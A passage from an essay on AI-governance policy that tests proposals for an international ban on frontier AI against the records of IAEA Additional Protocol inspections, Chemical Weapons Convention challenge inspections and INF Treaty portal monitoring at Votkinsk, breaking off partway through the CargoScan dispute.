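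This would matter less if governments could stay out of an AI ban whose terms they found threatening, as they could with a missile treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) expects states to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out, and MIRI's draft allows withdrawal with twelve months' notice. But Daley points out that some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side accepting rough parity, and an AI race may offer no such basis because the winner might gain a lasting monopoly.

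A worldwide ban would also have to cover states that did not want it. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, but say that stopping a determined holdout may take military force. The best precedents for those states are agreements that the winners of wars imposed on the losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and the inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but according to Coe and Vaynman, it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them in its attempts to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

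Being able to choose which treaties to join also protects governments more than it protects their citizens. A ruler will turn down a treaty that endangers the regime, but has no such reason to turn down one that endangers dissidents. A repressive government might even welcome an international excuse to search laboratories. A government's willingness to accept inspections therefore gives little assurance that they are safe for its citizens.

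### What evidence would move the estimate

Cases in which inspectors wanted more power than the treaty allowed are the most useful for learning whether inspectorates exceed their mandates. The argument from precedent would be stronger if member states usually refused the new powers or openly agreed to them, and weaker if officials took them without asking. MIRI's proposed inspectorate would start with more authority than inspectors who only measure and report. It could pause a training run, and in an emergency its director could change key thresholds for up to thirty days before the governing council had to approve.

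Counting countries makes more sense than counting treaties for repression at home, because each government writes and enforces its own laws. A hundred countries with clean records would lower the bound to 3 percent, if their experiences were independent. Prosecutions of journalists or researchers under laws that implement a treaty would weaken the argument, while court rulings that held inspectors to ordinary search rules would strengthen it.

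Yudkowsky and Soares cite no study of whether countries became less free after they joined an inspection treaty. A good study would measure how civil liberties changed after a country joined and compare that change with the trend in similar countries that joined later. It would also have to separate the effects of inspections from those of domestic reform, because Gorbachev loosened controls at home in the same years that he accepted foreign inspectors. In a simple comparison, freedoms that had other causes would appear to result from inspections.

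The relevant evidence on domination is whether strong states admitted inspectors on the same terms as weak ones, and whether weak states could refuse without punishment. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are among the advocates, cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban. The strike shows that a strong state will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology. If inspections supplied the targets or the pretext, it would also be an example of the domination that critics fear.

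## Nuclear inspections under the IAEA Additional Protocol

The history of nuclear inspections tests Barnett's claim that inspection fails unless it expands. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq for years and missed a secret effort to build a bomb. The IAEA's member states responded by writing the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them into more places. The Protocol's record shows how far inspection expanded after this failure and how much say governments had in the expansion.

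### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting, inspection and monitoring to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Each does so under a legally binding comprehensive safeguards agreement, which applies to all nuclear material in the country, declared or not.

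In practice, inspectors mostly checked declared material at points agreed in advance. In Iraq, they accounted for the fuel of the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were doing undeclared work on uranium enrichment, and engineers were installing electromagnetic enrichment machines at a separate plant at Tarmiya. Inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings or the Tarmiya plant. The programme came to light only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council imposed much more intrusive inspections.

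The IAEA could already ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but asking amounted to an accusation, and North Korea refused one in 1993. Inspectors needed a way to visit undeclared places without starting a diplomatic crisis each time.

The IAEA's staff divided their ideas for reform into those that existing agreements already allowed, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants, and those that needed new legal authority. The IAEA could start on the first group at once, and the staff put the second group to the member states. A committee open to all members negotiated the text of the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) examines the negotiation issue by issue. The IAEA's Board of Governors, which now has 35 member states, approved the text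 in May 1997.

### What states must declare

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* is the template for Additional Protocols. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline to sign a Protocol, but if it signs, it must accept every measure in the template.

The older agreements covered nuclear material, and the Protocol adds the industry and research around it. A government must report its uranium mines, describe every building on a nuclear site, and list the factories that make certain equipment, such as the rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges. It must also report exports of specialized equipment and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the government must update most of it every year. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) is a handbook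 for the officials who fill in the forms.

The most delicate reporting requirement concerns research. A government must report the research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds, authorizes or controls, even if no nuclear material is involved. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment and a few other sensitive subjects. The IAEA receives only a general description of the work and its location, which is less intrusive than the tracking of scientists that the consultants of 1946 feared. But governments must still try to find out what some private laboratories are doing.

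### Where inspectors may go

Complementary access is the IAEA's right under the Protocol to visit places beyond those covered by ordinary nuclear inspections. The grounds for a visit depend on the place.

| Place | Grounds for a visit | If the state cannot give access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any part of a declared nuclear site, and declared mines and stores of material | A selective check that nothing is undeclared; the IAEA needs no suspicion | The Protocol offers no substitute |
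| Factories and laboratories that the state declared under the Protocol | A question about the declarations, or an inconsistency in them | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | The same, and inspectors begin by taking environmental samples | The state must make the same effort, at an adjacent place or by other means |

The right to visit any place the IAEA names comes close to a challenge inspection, except that the agency makes the request rather than a rival state. Of the Protocol's access rights, it also has the most restrictions. The Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors may not simply work through the list of a country's laboratories.

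The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an ordinary visit, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This would have mattered at Tuwaitha, because two hours may be long enough to lock up some papers but is too short to dismantle an enrichment laboratory.

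Environmental sampling makes it harder to hide past nuclear work. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloth, and laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone has enriched the uranium. In 2024 the IAEA collected 633 environmental samples, according to its annual report, and its network included 26 qualified laboratories outside the agency. China, Russia, Brazil and the United States have laboratories in that network, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), so no single government controls the analysis.

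The host country may also send officials to accompany the inspectors, as long as they do not slow them down. It can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security rules, or keep inspectors from learning how to make nuclear weapons. Inspectors must still be able to establish that the site holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. In the United States, the *Code of Federal Regulations* provides for an advance team from the Commerce Department, which can help a company prepare and identify export-controlled technology or national security information before the inspectors arrive.

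A state can also reject individual inspectors. The IAEA sends it the names of officials the Board has approved, and the state has three months to object to any of them, without having to give a reason. A government can use this right to exclude an inspector it suspects of spying, but a government that is cheating can also use it to keep out the best centrifuge expert.

### A visit to Turquzabad

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran, and urged the IAEA to inspect it. Iran had not declared the site. It had signed an Additional Protocol but never ratified it, and was then applying it voluntarily under the 2015 nuclear deal.

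In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared material and activities and gave it the detailed information behind the questions, according to an IAEA report (2025). The agency cited a clause of the Protocol that entitles a state to explain itself. Normally the state gets this chance before the IAEA asks for a visit. If a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, the visit can come first, but the IAEA may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain.

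Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad that year, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium in them. The IAEA asked Iran where the particles had come from. In 2020 it found more at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and Marivan, after Iran had kept inspectors out for months. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in a statement published by the IAEA that Iran had given no technically credible explanation. The agency had concluded that the three sites belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s.

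Getting from the samples to that conclusion had taken about six years. The sampling worked well in showing that uranium had been in a place where Iran had declared none, but inspectors could not compel anyone to tell them where it had gone. The case also shows that a hostile government can point inspectors at a target. There is good reason to trust the IAEA's finding because it rested on physical evidence the agency had gathered itself, but Netanyahu had still influenced which sites got international attention.

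Few visits lead to a dispute like this one. The IAEA made 183 complementary access visits in 2018, up from 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Protocols were in force in 134 states in 2018, so the agency averaged about 1.4 visits per state. These visits made up about 6 percent of its 3,011 field verifications that year.

### The broader conclusion

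If a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that *all* of the state's nuclear material did, which it calls the broader conclusion. To reach it, the agency must find no sign that anyone diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities.

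Finding no sign of a secret plant does not prove that there is none. The conclusion is a judgment that the IAEA makes each year from declarations, visits, samples, satellite images and trade data. The agency will withhold it even from a state it does not suspect. According to an EU statement to the Board (2026), inspectors found nothing that suggested a weapons effort in Ukraine, but Ukraine did not receive the conclusion for 2025 because they could not verify certain material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control.

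Once a country has the broader conclusion, the IAEA can apply "integrated safeguards", which usually means fewer routine inspections because the agency relies on the wider information instead. The United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for the fourth year running, and Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, notes that this allows the IAEA to streamline its checks there. In 2024, about 71 of the 75 states with the conclusion had integrated safeguards, according to the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. These states opened more places to inspectors and can then receive fewer visits, so inspections do not always increase over time.

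The 2024 figures come from the IAEA. The 2025 figures come from a summary by Japan's nuclear regulator (原子力規制庁), *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* ("Publication of the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025") (2026).

| States | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under IAEA safeguards of any kind | 190 | 190 |
| With both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force | 137 | 138 |
| Of these, received the broader conclusion | 75 | 75 |
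| Of these, IAEA still evaluating whether anything is undeclared | 61 | 63 |
| No conclusion, because of an outdated agreement for states with little nuclear material | 15 | 11 |

In 2025 the IAEA could reach only a partial conclusion about Iran because it could not check material at sites that had come under military attack that June.

The IAEA does much of its monitoring with equipment. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

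### Who stayed out

The Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reported that 47 states with safeguards agreements had no Protocol in force in June 2025. Many of them have hardly any nuclear material, but Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had signed, both have nuclear power stations and have enriched uranium. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) describes how they instead inspect each other through a joint agency that works alongside the IAEA.

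Brazil gave its reason publicly in its 2008 National Defense Strategy, which rules out any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have Protocols on easier terms, because the IAEA Board let each of them choose which measures to accept. Four chose versions that mainly concern their nuclear dealings with other countries. The United States accepted the whole model Protocol, with an exception for "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and for the places and information connected with them. The United States decides what falls under the exception, and the IAEA cannot overrule it. The American Protocol came into force in 2009, more than ten years after the United States signed it.

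The underlying safeguards are also uneven. In the nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA checks only facilities it selects from those the government offers. In 2024 there were ten such facilities across the five states, according to the JAEA. Worldwide, the IAEA did field work at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations that year.

Critics object that nuclear-armed countries can choose what to show inspectors, while those that renounced nuclear weapons must open their laboratories. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and the IAEA checks only specified items there. Israel's prime minister drew inspectors' attention to Turquzabad, in Iran, although Israel does not accept comparable inspections itself.

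The usual reply is that safeguards exist to detect a state secretly making nuclear weapons. The United States makes them openly and the NPT recognizes its status as a nuclear-weapon state, so inspectors would learn nothing new by finding signs of a weapons programme in its laboratories. Inspections in Japan, by contrast, help South Korea judge whether Japan is secretly making weapons. Those who make this argument add that American companies should carry the same inspection burden as their foreign competitors. President Johnson offered to open civilian plants to inspectors in 1967 partly because West Germany and Japan worried that safeguards would put their industries at a disadvantage.

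This explains why the IAEA spends so little effort in the nuclear-weapon states, but it does not answer Brazil's complaint that those five states promised in the NPT to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and have kept their arsenals. More inspections of American power stations would not change that. The inequality comes from the NPT, and the Protocol added to the obligations of the states that already had the heavier ones. An AI ban would need to copy this unequal arrangement only if it let a few governments continue the research, as Ball feared, rather than applying to every country.

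### The Protocol and the three outcomes

In 2012, the IAEA came closest to being accused of exceeding its mandate. Its staff had been developing a new way to plan inspections, based on a judgment about each country as a whole instead of a standard checklist for each plant. Russia and several other states objected that the Board had not approved this approach and that the staff might use it to treat countries differently for political reasons. The agency had to explain the approach in long reports in 2013 and 2014, and it assured its members that it was claiming no new rights.

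The IAEA has kept the method. Its staff now work out how a given country could obtain material for a bomb and how long each route would take, and concentrate on the quick ones. The IAEA says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination". When it applied a revised version of the method to 45 states, the expected number of yearly visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. These figures are the agency's own, and a count of visits cannot show whether it chose its targets fairly. Still, when governments thought the agency was overstepping, they made it account for its actions, and it gained no new right to enter buildings. That counts against the idea that inspectorates escape their members' control.

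Governments expanded the IAEA's powers in 1997 after inspections had failed, as Barnett's argument would predict. But each state decided whether to accept the expansion, and the new powers still concerned nuclear material. The IAEA still cannot arrest or fine anyone, or order a plant to close.

The Protocol gives inspectors no authority over private citizens. If it leads to repression at home, that will come from the national laws that governments pass to collect the declarations and let inspectors in. A repressive government could most easily abuse the duty to report private research, because that duty gives officials a respectable reason to ask scientists what they are working on.

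Domination is the hardest of the three to dismiss. Strong states refuse to accept some of what they ask of others, and they apply pressure. Hiroshima Prefecture (2026) tracks efforts to make a Protocol a condition for buying nuclear technology, and a country that wants a foreign reactor may have little choice. The EU calls the Protocol part of the "current verification standard" and wants every state to have one. Yet Argentina and Brazil refused the Protocol and kept their nuclear industries. They are fairly large countries with their own technology, and a small state that depends on imported reactors and fuel would find it harder to refuse.

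## Chemical weapons inspections and the challenge inspection nobody has requested

Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA decides when to ask for a visit to an undeclared place. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives that decision to governments. Any of its 193 members can demand a challenge inspection of any site in any other member country, and the accused government has no legal right to refuse. No government is known to have used this power, which MIRI cites as a precedent for its draft treaty on superintelligence.

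### Thousands of routine inspections, no challenge

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Members declare any weapons they hold, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle certain dangerous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations. They made 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017, or more than 300 a year, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article. By 2018 the inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 97 percent of members' declared stockpiles.

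These visits are the best evidence that advocates of an AI ban can draw from the Convention, because there are so many of them and they include private companies as well as armies. But the host country has declared each site beforehand and has had time to prepare.

Challenge inspections have no such record. In the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025), the Director-General told members that none of them had requested one since 1997. No member had requested a formal investigation of alleged use either, which is the Convention's procedure for determining whether chemical weapons have been used. Two disputes in 2026, over a poisoning in Russia and alleged chlorine attacks in Sudan, could have prompted a first request, but accounts published up to the end of November mention none.

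### The procedure, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention establishes the right to a challenge inspection, and Part X of the Verification Annex sets most of the timetable.

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | None | The accuser names the state, the site, the airport or other point of entry, its concern and the information behind it. The request goes to the Director-General and the 41-member Executive Council at once. |
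| Vote | Within 12 hours of the request | The Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters majority of all its members. |
| Notice | At least 12 hours before inspectors arrive | The Director-General sends the request to the accused government. |
| Exit records | Within 12 hours of arrival | The accused government starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| Perimeter | Within 24 hours of arrival | The accused government accepts the accuser's boundary or proposes another. If the inspectors disagree, it takes them to its own boundary to continue the talks. |
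| Deadlock | 72 hours after they reach that boundary | The accused government's boundary becomes final. |
| Inspection | 84 hours, unless the accused government agrees to more | Inspectors interview, observe and take samples under managed access. |
| Report | After the inspection | Inspectors report the facts and how much access they got, and the Council reviews the case. |

The voting rule favors the country requesting an inspection. The Council can stop a request only if at least 31 members vote that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, so being absent or undecided has the same effect as supporting the inspection. Neither the requesting country nor the country to be inspected may vote. No single country can veto an inspection under this rule. Baruch sought a similar limit in 1946, when he wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing penalties for violators.

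The timetable also gives the accused government time to move a good deal of equipment. The 12 hours' notice, the 24 hours at the point of entry and the 72 hours at the boundary add up to four and a half days, not counting travel. The vehicle records should show any such movement, but the government keeps them until the inspectors secure the site. It does not have to start them until 12 hours after the inspectors land, which can be a full day after it learned which site they wanted to see.

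The government cannot use the boundary talks to exclude a suspect building, because the Annex requires any alternative boundary it proposes to enclose the whole area that the accuser named. But it can propose a boundary that is too wide, which Greengarden points out would keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they watched the exits and give the government more places to hide things.

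Inside the site, the government can remove secret papers and cover equipment, and the inspectors must use the least intrusive methods that still let them do their work. But the government must also "make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance". If it refuses to open a room because military codes are kept there, it must show in some other way that the room contains no nerve gas, perhaps by letting an inspector test the ventilation filters. It must also try to reach agreement with the inspectors on any alternatives to full access that it offers.

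The accuser can ask to send an observer. The accused government can refuse, but the final report must record the refusal. The Council later considers whether anyone broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. A rich country could easily afford the bill but might worry more about embarrassment, since every member receives the report.

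### Syria's hidden weapons

In August 2013 a sarin attack in Syria killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's count. President Obama threatened a military strike, Russia urged Syria to join the Convention, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined that September. Its consent was legal but given under threat. The UN Security Council then required Syria to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site.

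Syria declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. The OPCW (2026) has verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. But one inspector explained that inspectors could only confirm the removal of what Syria had declared.

Chemical attacks continued. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 during the civil war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government. Most involved chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the Convention treats as a weapon only when someone intends to use it as one.

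No member requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in Syria in 2014, which could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council added a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible. After the mechanism blamed the Syrian government, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. The OPCW later began assigning blame itself, and in 2020 it held Assad's government responsible for two sarin attacks in 2017 on the town of Ltamenah. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (al-bab, 2021) points out that Syria had therefore either left some sarin out of its declaration or resumed making it.

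The OPCW's Executive Council had meanwhile found a way to inspect a suspect site without a challenge request. In November 2016 it decided that inspectors would visit the Barzah research center, outside Damascus, twice a year, with access to every room. On January 19, 2017, the inspectors told Syria that they would come ten days later. Syria postponed the visit, citing security, and let them in on February 25, more than five weeks after the notice. They did not inspect every area. On that visit and the next, in November, they found no chemicals on the Convention's control lists and no activity that broke its rules.

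Like the IAEA after Iraq, the inspectorate gained new powers because its existing ones had failed, which fits Barnett's prediction. But each state could decide whether to accept the Additional Protocol, while the Council imposed the Barzah visits on Syria. The Council was acting within a treaty that Syria had joined, and it ordered the extra visits in response to a series of chemical attacks, so this is weak evidence of an inspectorate running out of control. It does show that a government can agree to one set of inspections and later face others that it would not have chosen.

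### The inspection Washington did not request in 2018

On April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killing about 43 people. The Fact-Finding Mission reached Syria within days but could not enter Douma for almost another week, partly because of explosives and a hostile crowd. It later concluded that the attackers had used a chemical containing reactive chlorine.

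The United States, Britain and France did not wait, and on April 14 they struck three sites with more than 100 missiles, 76 of them aimed at Barzah. American officials called it a center for chemical weapons research. Scientists who worked there said they had been developing medicines, and the OPCW had found nothing on its two visits.

Paul Walker, a chemical weapons expert at the environmental group Green Cross, asked why Washington had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. Greengarden argues that it should have. The three governments could give exact coordinates, as the procedure requires. Twelve Council members had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and backed the strikes, one more than the eleven needed to prevent the Council from blocking the request. Syria could have had as little as 12 hours' notice instead of more than five weeks. It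 would also have had to record departing vehicles and would have faced pressure to admit an American observer.

That argument is stronger on procedure than on what an inspection would have achieved. Inspectors who found chlorine in a laboratory that made medicines would still have had to connect it to an attack. Assad might have refused to admit them, which would have been illegal but hard to prevent. The three governments also wanted to punish the attack on Douma, which an inspection could not do. Still, inspectors could have checked the governments' intelligence about Barzah while the building was standing.

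Evidence of what Syria had hidden emerged after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 an OPCW team working with the new government found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has since stopped funding efforts to find and destroy such weapons.

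A challenge inspection in 2018 might not have found the bombs, because the accusing government has to name a site and foreign governments may not have known where to look. Even with a willing host, the work was slow. The OPCW (2026) reports that its staff had hoped to see undeclared items at one military base in 2025, but they and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit until January 2026 because nobody could guarantee the team's safety.

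### Why governments hold back

An accused government can request an inspection in return. If the United States had asked to inspect Barzah, Syria could have asked to inspect an American base, where inspectors might learn things unrelated to chemical weapons. Greengarden suggests that several governments make a request together to spread the risk, and expects the Council to reject a retaliatory request as frivolous. That looks too optimistic, because stopping Syria's request would take 31 votes, the same number as stopping an American one, and eleven members friendly to Syria could keep the Council from reaching it.

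The accuser also has to explain its suspicion, which may mean revealing a spy or the capabilities of a satellite. In 2000 the United States said Iran held several thousand tons of chemical weapons, but it never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist, thought Washington might have been reluctant to disclose its intelligence. Greengarden replies that in Syria thousands of phone videos could have replaced secret sources. The videos are good evidence of attacks, but they do not show which building the chemicals came from.

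Inspectors might also find nothing. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada warned that a government could then claim the inspection had proved its innocence, even if others still suspected it. The Convention lets an accuser request any number of further inspections. But each search that found nothing would make the next request look more like harassment, and the Council reviews every challenge for abuse.

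Governments have gentler ways to raise a suspicion than a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, a member can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another member, which has ten days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can ask for more, and the Council may have the Director-General set up a group of experts to study the evidence. The accuser can then call for a special session of the Council. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a member must try all such consultations before it requests a challenge inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the text supports its position. A draft said that members "shall" first try to clarify a dispute, but negotiators changed this to "should, whenever possible". They also wrote that this does not affect the right to a challenge inspection.

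Western governments asked Russia formal questions about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, rather than request a challenge inspection. The two sides exchanged questions in 2021 but could not agree on the basic facts, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that five European governments asked Russia in March 2026 about evidence that Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin. Russia replied eight days later. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France was still writing to the Council about the case in May. A challenge inspection is poorly suited to such a case because a killer needs only a tiny amount of poison and the accusers may have no site to name.

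This excuse is weaker for Sudan. Media outlets and human rights groups have accused its army of using chlorine in 2024, including at an oil refinery that its enemies in the civil war then controlled. The army's government denies it. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the Washington Post published documents that the newspaper said pointed to 290 chemical munitions and to two sites linked to making and testing them. Experts told the Post that proof would require access to sites and witnesses. Middle Eastern security officials had supplied the material. Leaking lets a government spread an accusation without having to defend it before the Council.

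The United States had already made its own accusation. It said that Sudan's national investigation could not replace one by the OPCW (allAfrica, *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026), and it imposed sanctions (Free Press Journal, *Sudan Chemical Weapons Row Escalates As US Sanctions Take Effect*). Sudan complained that the United States had given no proof to its embassy or to the OPCW (allAfrica, *Sudan Again Rejects U.S. Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026), but said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*, 2026). A request for a challenge inspection would have tested that offer, though the war would have been the main practical obstacle.

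An AI treaty could spare governments some of these worries by letting certain events trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation.

### What an unused power can show

Because nobody has requested a challenge inspection, the record provides no evidence that such inspections are harmless. With no cases, the formula for clean records cannot rule out even a 100 percent risk. Advocates of an AI ban can still fairly cite the Convention's routine inspections, and Article IX shows that 193 governments were willing to accept challenge inspections in principle.

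For almost thirty years, strong states could have used Article IX to force inspections of weaker states' military bases, and none has tried. This is some evidence that states would not abuse such a right. But much of this restraint may come from fear of retaliation, which might not carry over to AI. Nearly every country has a base or chemical plant that it would not want foreigners to search, whereas many have no large AI data centers. Under an AI treaty, those countries could accuse the United States or China without having any large data centers that could be inspected in return.

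Defenders of challenge inspections can reply that they work by deterrence, since a government that knows inspectors could arrive at any site may decide not to build a secret weapons plant. This may well have happened somewhere, but a plant that was never built leaves no evidence. Assad's government was not deterred from keeping undeclared weapons and continuing to use chlorine, even though every other member had the right to send inspectors. Tucker thought the deterrent would weaken with disuse, because each year without a request would make the first one more politically charged and raise the standard of proof that others expected. Even if challenge inspections do deter cheating, that would not reassure someone who fears their abuse.

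Exercises offer more direct evidence. The United States hosted a full trial inspection in 2001. In May 2025, according to the OPCW, 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practice challenge inspections and investigations of attacks, with live chemical agents present. Exercises can show whether a team collects samples properly and whether the deadlines are realistic. They show less about how a hostile government would behave, because the hosts have volunteered. The organizers of a 2011 exercise said that the host in a real case would most likely be uncooperative.

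Some members have not completed basic preparations that the Convention requires. In mid-2025, 51 of the 193 had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

In 2018, American officials believed that Assad had stored some of his chemicals in schools and apartment buildings. Article IX covers any location, so a foreign government could have asked for inspectors to search an apartment building in Syria with as little as 12 hours' notice, though none ever has. This provision is probably the closest existing precedent for the home searches that a ban on cheap AI training might one day require.

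## Mutual inspections between Washington and Moscow under the INF Treaty and New START

The United States and Russia have inspected each other's nuclear forces hundreds of times, whereas no government has used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Washington and Moscow sent their own officials rather than international inspectors, first under the INF Treaty of 1987 and later under New START, which was in force from 2011 to 2026.

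### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Inspectors could watch each side destroy its existing missiles. Checking that the Soviet Union was not building new ones was harder, because it still made the SS-25, a legal missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20.

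Workers had assembled both the SS-20 and the SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant by rail in similar canisters. The second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long in the SS-25, according to an official American history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimeter difference inside a closed canister.

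The two governments agreed on portal monitoring, in which inspectors live beside a plant and check what comes out. From July 1988, up to 30 Americans could watch the gate of the plant at Votkinsk day and night for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but had no right to enter the plant. The treaty's inspection protocol (hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists) set out how they could inspect each vehicle that left.

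| Vehicle leaving the plant | What inspectors could do |
| --- | --- |
| Too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage | Weigh and measure it, and nothing more |
| Large and heavy enough, but declared to hold no such missile | Look inside; the host had to show that any large container or covered object was harmless |
| Declared to hold a missile at least as large and heavy as a banned one | Weigh and measure the canister and take an image of its contents; eight times per calendar year, look inside the canister |

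When inspectors looked inside a canister, the missile stayed in place and Soviet escorts were present. The inspectors measured the length and diameter of the missile's stages, which was enough to identify an SS-25 without revealing how it worked. They chose which canisters to open, so a Soviet official who hid an SS-20 could not be sure its canister would stay closed.

The United States was not making a legal missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had less to check, but it still monitored an American plant for the sake of reciprocity. Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. Soviet inspectors observed every vehicle that left the plant. If a vehicle was large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage, they used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether its cargo was longer than 3.68 meters and wider than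 1.02 meters, the dimensions of that stage.

The inspectors had less freedom than almost anyone around them. In the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Phyllis Sanders, an American nurse who also took shifts as an inspector at Votkinsk, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, Soviet officials often refused, and escorts accompanied them on every trip. In Utah, clubs and businesses invited the Soviet inspectors to give talks, but American escorts drove them there and the rules forbade visits to private homes. The protocol also required inspectors to obey local law and stay out of the host's internal affairs. If the host found that an inspector had broken the rules, the other government had to remove that person from its list of inspectors immediately.

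### The missile that left without an X-ray

The American government considered CargoScan essential at Votkinsk. This oversized X-ray machine could measure a missile's second stage through the wall of a railcar, but it was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the inspectors arrived. Until then, they relied on outside measurements and the eight canister openings a year.

Soviet officials then raised objections about X-ray safety, the storage of the magnetic tapes and the operating procedures. On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander, Lt. Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. The Soviets, who had not accepted that CargoScan was ready, refused. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it for more than a week.

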